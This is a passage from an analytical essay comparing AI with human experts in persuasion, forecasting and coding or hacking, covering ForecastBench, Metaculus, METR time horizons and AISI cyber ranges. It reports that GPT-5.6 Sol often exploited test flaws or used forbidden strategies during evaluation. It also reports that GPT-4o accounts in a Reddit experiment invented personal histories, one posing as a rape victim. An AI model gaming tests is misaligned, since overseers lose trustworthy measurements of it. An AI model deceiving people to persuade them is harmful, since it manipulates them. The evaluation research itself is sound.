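In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again. In the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people re-rated their views five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. Its advantage in donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

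Much of the effect may fade early. In the earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, compared with about 14% of AI's effect in the longer follow-up. The models and issues differed, so the two results don't reliably show how fast the effect fades. But they suggest that a conversation shortly before a vote could matter much more than the same conversation months earlier.

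An effect that lasts for months is still notable, because politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain it. Someone who wanted lasting influence would probably have to repeat the conversations. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or it might teach people to distrust the AI, as the quiz takers did after catching it arguing for wrong answers. These experiments can't show which would happen, because no participant had an ongoing relationship with the AI.

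### Getting people to listen

All of the participants in these studies were volunteers, most were paid, and they were talking to strangers. A friend or a family doctor might be far more persuasive than a debating champion because people already trust them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and note that a 14-minute text conversation is hard to arrange with someone who hasn't signed up for one.

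Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is even harder. The 2026 US midterm elections illustrate the first difficulty. A growing number of campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters, and the systems could manage thousands of conversations a day (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). But at one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied (Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026).

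A campaign's average effect on the people it targets is the share who take part multiplied by the effect on those who do. If 1.7% of voters had a conversation with an AI that moved them by 12.9 points, as in the experiments, the average shift would be about 0.2 points. Canvassers who moved people by 6.9 points would match that by talking to 3.2% of the same voters. So even if AI is nearly twice as persuasive per conversation, it loses that advantage if people are twice as willing to talk to a human.

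AI could still be cheaper. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving is useful for a campaign, but it is much smaller than the gap between the cost of running a chatbot and a canvasser's hourly pay, because the campaign has to pay to get voters' attention with either method.

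Tadepalli concludes that AI's lead in studies hasn't translated into real-world persuasion, and cites the election results as further evidence. Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertisements by spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by around four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversational AI, because advertisements can't respond to viewers and many other things affect an election. The low reply rate is stronger evidence. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

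The best field evidence on the other side comes from researchers in Zurich who secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, an experiment that many people think should never have happened. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users. In OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated written arguments, the same model had ranked at about the 78th. Some accounts invented personal histories, including one that posed as a rape victim, so their success can't be credited to argument alone. The accounts also didn't have to get people to listen, as the election chatbots did, because people who post on the forum have already agreed to.

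## Forecasting: is a human panel from 2024 a fair comparison?

Persuasion researchers recruited more skilled persuaders as AI improved, but ForecastBench, the best-known comparison in forecasting, still relies on superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI had probably matched the superforecasters, Good Judgment replied that AI had caught up with human results that were two years old. Part of this dispute is about how ForecastBench scores forecasts, and part can be checked against contests where people still compete.

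### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. For a single forecast of 80%, the two possible scores are:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerated confidence makes the score worse. If events of some kind happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.16, while one who says 100% will average 0.20.

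In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI on the leaderboard. They called the gap modest because it was smaller than the 0.03 improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. AI had already overtaken the general public by then, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year.

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a converted score called the Brier Index:

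index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. The conversion doesn't change anyone's rank, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*.

### Comparing people and AI on different questions

ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from data series. An example is whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction platforms where people bet on or forecast events. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties, including at least one death, by a certain date. A system's overall score is the average of its scores on the two types.

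The superforecasters have never seen most of these questions, and some questions are much harder than others, so comparing raw Brier scores would be unfair. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. ForecastBench tries to correct for difficulty by estimating it for each question and subtracting it from the forecaster's score.

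For market questions, the estimate of difficulty is the market's own error. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, gives the numbers for the 39 superforecasters who took part:

1. Their Brier score was 0.0830 on the 57 market questions whose answers were known by August 2026.
2. The market prices on the day the forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.1003 on the same questions.
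3. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.0173, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173.
4. Adding back the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596. This makes the result look like a Brier score again.
5. On the Brier Index, that is 75.6.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the scores of the forecasters who answered them. Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 and an old AI model scores 0.15 on the 2024 questions, where lower is better. On a 2026 set, the old model scores 0.20 and a new model scores 0.14. The old model did 0.05 worse on the second set, so the adjustment treats those questions as 0.05 harder. The new model's adjusted score on the 2024 scale is therefore 0.09, slightly better than the superforecasters' score, even though the new model and the superforecasters never answered the same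 question.

The main assumption is that a harder question is harder by the same amount for everyone. In the example, the 2026 questions might be harder only for the old model, because it has no information about recent events. The adjustment would then give the new model too much credit. To limit this problem, ForecastBench leaves models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. But then no model that answered the 2024 questions can still be in the estimate in 2026, so the two years have to be compared through a series of models, and each step can add error.

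Dominus found that beating the market by a given amount takes less skill on some market questions than on others, although the assumption is that it takes the same skill on all of them. When a question is harder for the market by 0.10, the average forecaster's score gets worse by only about 0.07, so gaining on the market is easier when the market is unsure. A forecaster who happened to get many uncertain questions would look too good. The superforecasters' questions weren't unusual enough for this to matter much, and correcting for the mix moves their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

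Prediction markets may also have changed since 2024. They grew from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry by 2026, as Astral Codex Ten describes, and some AI companies say they trade on them profitably. If prices are more accurate than they were in 2024, they are harder to beat, and the adjustment favors the humans too much. The reported crossover would then be too late, whereas people usually worry that an old baseline makes it too early.

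The index can also mislead anyone who compares it across dates. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cited a superforecaster score of 80.3 on market questions. By August, the score had fallen to 75.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but the average difficulty in step 4 had gone up.

### What the July result supports

The leading system in July came from Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, as mentioned earlier, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. If the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were as accurate as the superforecasters, gaps at least as large as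 theirs would appear by chance about one time in six or seven. The table accompanying the announcement, which de Neufville reproduces, still had the superforecaster median in the top row.

None of these was an equivalence test, but Dominus's figures allow a rough one for market questions, on which Cassi ranked above the superforecasters. In August, Cassi led the market by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' 95% interval was 0.0016 to 0.0354. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 90% interval for the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters runs from a lead of about 0.025 for Cassi to a lead of about 0.016 for the superforecasters.

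An equivalence test would therefore succeed only with a margin of at least 0.025. That is wider than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025, which was 0.020 across both types of question. A margin that wide would be useless, because the test could find GPT-4.5 equivalent to the superforecasters when it was clearly behind them.

The evidence on dataset questions is stronger, at least in the number of systems. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board that covers only those questions. Until shortly before, only one had. But all 17 were compared with the same human score, so if the superforecasters did worse than usual in July 2024, all 17 benefited.

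The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement, because dataset questions mostly reward looking up data and working out how often things happen. Good Judgment doubts that the two types are so different, and points to market questions about whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster could approach both with a database. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Those questions were almost settled, so they left little room for judgement.

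### Are AI systems copying the market?

AI systems on ForecastBench's main leaderboard receive the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues noticed that several models were copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. In July 2026, Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the new leading models were also copying the price.

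Dominus did something close to that a month later by working out what a pure copier would score. Submitting the price from the prompt would score 70.9 on the index, and submitting the latest price on the due date would score 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so copying a price can't by itself account for either result. Cassi may still start from the price and adjust it a little, but so did the humans, who had also seen the prices. One superforecaster wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

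Copying the market price explains much more of the ordinary models' scores. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the price. Their median score was 51.5 without it, barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored even higher by submitting the price unchanged.

Murphy tested the systems that led the leaderboard in April 2026 on 400 questions from the previous autumn. He compared them with a baseline that used no AI, only the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions. The baseline scored 69.9. An earlier entry from Cassi scored 70.8, which wasn't significantly better. Murphy's own system scored 73.3 and was the only one to beat the baseline convincingly overall, but it had no significant lead on market questions alone.

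So a crossover on market questions means that AI matches or exceeds humans at improving on a market price, which is a narrower skill than forecasting from nothing. Good Judgment argues that superforecasters are better than AI at this. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time.

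They were right, but forecasting 92% instead of 100% for an event that happens adds less than 0.01 to the Brier score, and the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year. I would want many more questions before concluding that AI can't identify when a market is wrong.

### Could the leader just be lucky?

Anyone who enters enough systems in a contest will eventually have one that does well by chance. Dominus found 527 AI and human entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, and 442 of them were significantly less accurate than the market price the forecasters had seen. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found no entry that was significantly more accurate than the price.

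Without the correction, two entries, Cassi and the superforecaster median, were significantly better than the market. Chance alone could produce about that many. Ninety entries were good enough that they might have been level with the market, and if all of them were exactly level, around 2.5%, or just over two, would appear significantly better.

Dominus defends treating the superforecasters and Cassi differently from the rest on the grounds that other people had named both before the analysis began. This argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is much weaker for Cassi, which the institute named in July because it was at the top of the leaderboard. Most of the forecasts that put it there were presumably still in the August data, so naming it before the analysis doesn't remove the effect of luck on its results.

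Cassi's jump ahead of the trend is another reason to suspect some luck, because the entry that jumps furthest is usually both good and lucky. In April, the nearest AI scored 75.8 on market questions, about level with the market price at that date. By August, a Cassi entry dated 10 May was beating the price by 0.022. Bastani and colleagues had measured progress on these questions at about 0.015 a year, so this was more than a year's progress in a few months. The institute describes Cassi's changes since January as incremental, though the underlying models may also have improved a lot.

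The lead over the superforecasters was only 0.0047, which very little luck could produce. If two systems were as good as the humans and their errors were independent, the luckier one would on average appear about 0.005 ahead of the humans. Systems that answer the same questions share some of their luck, which reduces this effect, but there were far more than two systems, which increases it.

The best reply is that Cassi also finished sixth of 173 entrants in a bot tournament that Metaculus ran in spring 2026, where luck on ForecastBench's questions wouldn't help it. The evidence that Cassi is a very good forecaster is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is ahead of the superforecasters.

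### One system against a crowd

The objections so far suggest that the crossover was announced too early. But another objection is that a crowd's median is harder to beat than one person, which would mean AI may have passed the typical superforecaster well before July 2026.

That was a fair criticism of the comparison with GPT-4.5. It applies less to Cassi, which is itself a small crowd. The benefit of a crowd also depends on who is in it. In the spring tournament, according to Metaculus, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against a team of professionals (zero would be a draw), while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger groups did worse because they had to include weaker bots. By summer, combining all 274 bots gave a score of −12.1.

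Taking the median also partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint that the 2024 superforecasters worked mostly alone, because it cancels out many individual mistakes, which is one benefit of working in a team. It can't replace discussion, in which someone might mention a fact that nobody else had found, or updating forecasts when the news changes.

We don't know how much teamwork and updating would have helped, because ForecastBench's panel met only once. AI had been improving by about 0.016 a year across all questions, so each 0.01 that teamwork and updating took off the human score would have delayed the crossover by seven or eight months.

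### Professionals who are still competing

Metaculus avoids most of these problems by having people and AI forecast the same questions at the same time. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, answered 99 questions that the bots also answered between January and April 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

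Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It chose the AI team by ranking the bots on a separate set of questions and taking the top ten, so a bot that got lucky in the ranking would have had no advantage in the comparison with humans.

The teams' score on each yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(probability from the AI team / probability from the professionals)

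where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the AI team said 70%, the professionals said 80% and the event happened, the AI team scores −13. If the event didn't happen, the AI team had given 30% to the right outcome and the professionals only 20%, so it scores +41.

| Season | AI team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
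| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 |
| May to August 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to +6.1 |

(The last interval is a calculation from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.)

A score of −20 is like giving events that happened a 65% chance when the professionals gave them 80%. The AI team's score of −1.25 is like giving them 79%. Almost the whole gap closed between mid-2025 and early 2026, after a year in which AI had shown no clear improvement against the professionals.

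Metaculus warns that the spring result shouldn't be mistaken for a proven tie, but it is better evidence of parity than it first appears. The 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to +1.8, so Metaculus could have claimed parity if it had fixed a margin of 5 points in advance. Five points is roughly the difference between forecasting 76% and forecasting 80%. The summer result is weaker evidence of parity despite its smaller average gap, because its interval is wider and extends just past the same margin.

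The result also depends on the scoring rule. In spring, the professionals did better than the AI team on 64% of the questions. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen less than one time in a hundred. The professionals would have clearly won if the contest had counted questions won, but the average scores were nearly level because the AI team often won by larger margins.

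The results between teams hardly changed from spring to summer, but the best bot passed the median professional. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in spring, and only four did by summer. Comparing individuals is noisier than comparing teams, because the best of 274 bots probably had some luck and, unlike the AI team, was picked after the fact.

Forecasters on a live panel may also be using AI. De Neufville writes that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Metaculus professionals do this, the table compares AI with AI-assisted professionals, and AI could have overtaken unaided professionals earlier than these scores suggest.

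### The Metaculus Cup

AI has had its most visible success in the Metaculus Cup, Metaculus's most popular contest for people. Bots may enter but can't win prizes. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, a person was second with 621, and AI held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won.

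De Neufville, who works with a company whose AI came third in the spring Cup, compares these results to exhibition matches. That seems about right, because Metaculus doesn't pick a human team for the Cup and many entrants answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in the spring contest, in the top 3% of 1,130 people. But only 54 people had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, so it did worse than most of the people who answered that many. A bot can keep answering questions without losing interest, which gives it an advantage over the other thousand or so people that has little to do with judgement.

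Winning outright is stronger evidence, since the winner also had to beat the committed forecasters, but it shows only that the best of several AI entries beat everyone else once.

### Did the old panel give the wrong date?

AI first ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions on 29 June 2026, and the institute announced likely parity in July. The Metaculus teams were already nearly level on questions from January to April. So ForecastBench did not show a crossover well before AI could match people who were still competing, as it should have if the superforecasters' scores were badly out of date.

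Good Judgment's July reply cited the Metaculus contests as evidence that professionals led AI by a large margin. They did until the middle of 2025, but the 2026 results point the other way. Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench's design are mostly sound, and the 2024 panel isn't a fair test of superforecasters at their best. But using that panel doesn't seem to have made much difference to the date when AI matches superforecasters.

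This check is limited because Metaculus professionals aren't the same people as Good Judgment's superforecasters, and the questions Metaculus asks them resolve within months. Neither contest covers the long-range or unusual questions that Good Judgment's clients ask. Good Judgment says it hasn't found AI to be as good as its superforecasters on those questions, though it admits that its sample is small.

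As of early December 2026, the institute doesn't appear to have published results from the superforecaster round it planned for autumn. Good Judgment expects such a round only to reset the clock. It would at least allow a comparison on the same questions instead of through a chain of estimates, and show whether superforecasters can still beat the market by 0.017, as they did in 2024.

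## Coding and hacking: what human working time can show

Forecasting contests score people and AI on the same scale, so we can subtract one score from the other. Researchers who measure AI at coding and hacking more often report a time horizon, which is how long a task can take skilled humans and still be one the AI completes at a stated success rate. The human baseline for a time horizon consists of working times, so there is no human score to subtract from the AI's.

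### How researchers measure a time horizon

The best-known version is METR's. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. These professionals attempt self-contained tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and a program checks the result.

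METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

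Next, the AI attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β is how steeply its success falls each time the task length doubles. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At 80% success the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is

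t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/β)

For example, a hypothetical AI with α = 4.14 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of two hours. The curve predicts a 77% chance of success on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks, and the AI's 80% horizon is only 24 minutes.

The 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement, because the curve has just two parameters. METR points out that an AI's 80% horizon can fall when the AI gets better at tasks it usually fails, since those successes flatten the whole curve. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, says in the rest of its title that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

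The exact shape of the curve seems to matter less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, then tried a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and horizons of similar size. The paper still warns that the horizons depend on the human baseline and the type of task.

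A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with a two-hour horizon is also much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

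### Why a horizon isn't a crossover

A horizon does not include a human success rate, so an AI with a two-hour horizon could be well behind professionals if 90% of them succeed at two-hour tasks, or ahead of them if only 40% do.

Finding a crossover requires a second curve, for the people. Suppose that they succeed at 90% of one-hour tasks and that their success also falls as tasks get longer, but half as steeply as the AI's (β = 0.3 against 0.6). If the AI has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the two sides compare like this:

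| Task length | AI succeeds | People succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 74% | 79% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 68% |

With subscripts A for the AI and H for the humans, the curves cross where

log₂(t) = (α_A − α_H) / (β_A − β_H)

which in this case is at about four and a half hours. The AI has overtaken these people on shorter tasks but not on longer ones. If its horizon doubles to 54 hours, the crossing point moves to about 18 hours, so it quadruples. An AI can therefore gain on people much faster than its horizon suggests.

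A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* similarly argues from METR's data that horizons at a fixed success rate probably understate progress towards human level, because they require the same reliability at every task length. On the commenter's human-relative measure, AI would reach human level on METR's software tasks in early 2026, or in late 2026 with a stronger human baseline.

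A shift of less than a year is fairly small, given how much the horizons depend on the baseline. But this kind of estimate can be fragile. Under this formula, if people's success fell nearly as steeply as the AI's, with β = 0.5, one doubling of the AI's horizon would multiply the crossing length by 64. The data also don't distinguish someone who gave up on a long, dull task from someone who couldn't do it. The commenter agrees that METR needs better human baselines.

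### Giving both sides the same time

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, compared people and AI directly at several time budgets. It had seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster, and 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Because the tasks were scored rather than marked pass or fail, METR could compare how much people and AI achieved in a given time.

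As of late 2024, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts when given two hours per task. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total across separate attempts, of which the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best AI.

Comparing AI and experts at equal cost could give a different result. If an hour of AI work costs a tenth as much as an hour of expert work, the money that pays for eight expert hours would pay for 80 AI hours. In 2024 the additional hours might not have helped the AI much, because extra time improved its scores less than it improved the experts'. They would help a lot if later models made better use of extra time.

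The models tested in RE-Bench are now two years old, so the results are out of date, but they are still a good example of how to report a crossover because the time budget for each result is clear.

### METR's results in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues report that the best public models have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also find that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The second finding is much better evidence of a crossover than the first, because it compares AI with people on the same work.

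The people in this baseline are professionals, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they start each task with no prior context. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. On this evidence, AI has probably overtaken good contractors at well-specified coding tasks, but it may still be behind a senior engineer working on familiar code.

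Results are weaker where quality is a matter of judgement. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is odd, because METR's staff judged none of the AI designs useful. The bar may be lower than usefulness, or the staff may have mostly judged older models. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

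Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding, probably explains the gap. It works best when a computer can check success quickly. Many hacking exercises allow this, since an attempt either gets into the practice system or doesn't. It would therefore be surprising if AI improved quickly at coding but not at hacking exercises.

### Hacking horizons

Published hacking horizons have ranged from a few minutes to more than ten hours, and only part of the difference comes from better AI. In 2025, Sean Peters estimated that the best models could do hacking tasks that take humans about 6 minutes, with 50% success. In 2026, Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and estimated horizons near 3 hours, or 10.5 hours when it gave a model a larger computing budget. AISI estimated 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but at 80% success.

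An increase from 6 minutes to 3 hours is almost five doublings. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, five doublings take nearly two years, but the two studies were at most about a year apart, so AI progress at that pace explains only part of the gap. The choice of human times probably explains much of the rest. Peters's estimate relied heavily on the fastest times from hacking contests. If the fastest team solves a challenge in 6 minutes and a typical professional needs 30, an AI that solves such challenges half the time has a 6-minute horizon measured against the fastest team and a 30-minute horizon measured against the professional.

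Each standard suits a different purpose. The fastest contest time is close to the limit of what people can do, and it comes from whichever of many teams happened to be quickest on that challenge. A typical professional's time is a better guide to how much work the AI would save an ordinary attacker or defender.

Computing budgets matter about as much. Going from 3 hours to 10.5 hours is 1.8 doublings, or more than eight months of progress at the same pace, without a new model. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write, so that it can compare results over time, but it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In its larger simulations, it allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve with more.

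In those simulations, which AISI calls cyber ranges, the AI starts with access to a small company network that nobody is defending and has to carry out a long sequence of steps to attack it. In May 2026, AISI reported that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the first of its two ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. No model had completed the second range before, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which had failed. A model can therefore gain a capability between releases, when nobody outside the company is looking for it.

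None of these results shows when AI matches or exceeds human experts at hacking, because AISI and Lyptus measured how long people took, not how often they would fail. The live contests that Petrov and Volkov entered are better evidence of when this happens.

### Running out of long tasks

AISI's hacking tests include only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. In May, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time with the limit in place. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

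An AI can solve six out of six tasks and still fail at many others like them. If it could solve only 61% of all such tasks, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of solving six chosen at random. Repeating the same six tasks adds little information, because an AI that solves a task once usually solves it again. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

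METR had the same difficulty with its older tasks. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Weeks later, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

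Small decisions in the analysis also matter more when a test is nearly saturated. METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. The correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but timing people on them is expensive. At *TasteVal*'s figure of $119 an hour for expert time, four attempts at a 30-hour task would cost about $14,000. Four attempts at a task that takes a working month would cost about $80,000, and more if METR had to replace people who failed. Thirty such tasks would cost well over $2 million. The work would also take months, during which the models would improve.

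Researchers tend to time people on short tasks and estimate the times for long ones. AISI has only a few human times for its six longest tasks, and METR also has few for its longest. The human baseline is therefore least certain for the tasks that distinguish the best models.

METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% success but not at 99%, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result. This gap matters for hacking, where a single failure can alert the defenders.

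### Cheating

It can also be hard to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the test or used forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

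Suppose an AI solves half of two-hour tasks honestly and cheats on another 20%. Its success rate is 50% if researchers count the cheating as failure, 63% (50 out of 80) if they leave those attempts out, and 70% if they count them as successes. With the same slope as before, and the same shift at every task length, the AI's horizon would be 2, 3.6 or 5.3 hours, respectively.

Counting cheats as failures is right for most coding work, because a customer wants the program, not a trick that passes the test. The right rule is less clear for hacking. Finding an unintended way past an obstacle is much of what hackers do, so a cheat might be evidence of the skill the researchers want to measure. But exploiting a flaw in a test environment may be far easier than breaking into a real system. Reporting the horizon under each rule would let readers judge for themselves.

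### How far to trust the human times

Errors in the human times could more than double or halve METR's horizons, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found, though they barely change the doubling time. One of these errors makes tasks look shorter than they are. METR's average leaves out people who failed, so if someone works on a task for four hours and gets nowhere, those hours don't count. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the AI horizons rose by 28% to 47%, which is about two months of progress or less if horizons double every four months. Treating the human times as uncertain also widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

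METR thinks its human times are probably too long in another respect, because professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs know far more about the context. The two errors are in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The second error is larger if the AI is replacing an experienced member of staff than if it is replacing a newcomer.

Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared that difficulty with the human time. The assumption roughly held over most of the range, but tasks that take people about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes.

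An AI whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The two jumps look identical on a chart of horizons, and with a doubling time of four months, each looks like 13 months of progress. But a modest improvement could carry a model through most of the flat stretch in a single release.

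When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch, their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Their curves also moved the horizons of some older models outside METR's 95% intervals. The biggest changes were for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range that leading coding models passed long ago.

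Hacking may have its own flat and steep stretches. AISI's 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be in the middle of METR's flat region, but AISI uses different tasks, whose difficulty may rise differently with human time. AISI could check this with the same method if it had enough tasks at each length.

The overall trend held up surprisingly well in this analysis. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI a general ability score, which they estimated partly from the human times but did not convert into minutes or hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. So METR's chart seems to be a good record of how fast AI has improved at software tasks, even if the minutes and hours on its axis aren't always comparable.

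That reassurance is limited because Nguyen and Fithian assumed, without testing, that METR's tasks represent real software work and that human time means the same thing from one task to the next. They also see no reason to expect the same straight line to hold for tasks much longer than today's.

Human working time does not predict how hard a task is for AI in every skill. In an earlier METR study of video understanding, it was a poor predictor of AI success. Before anyone uses time horizons for phishing, they should check whether emails that take people longer to write are also harder for AI to write well. That seems doubtful, because people spend much of the time looking up the recipient, which an AI does in seconds.

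### Are horizons much shorter in real work?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI with horizons calculated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the same models at 80% success, the calculated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

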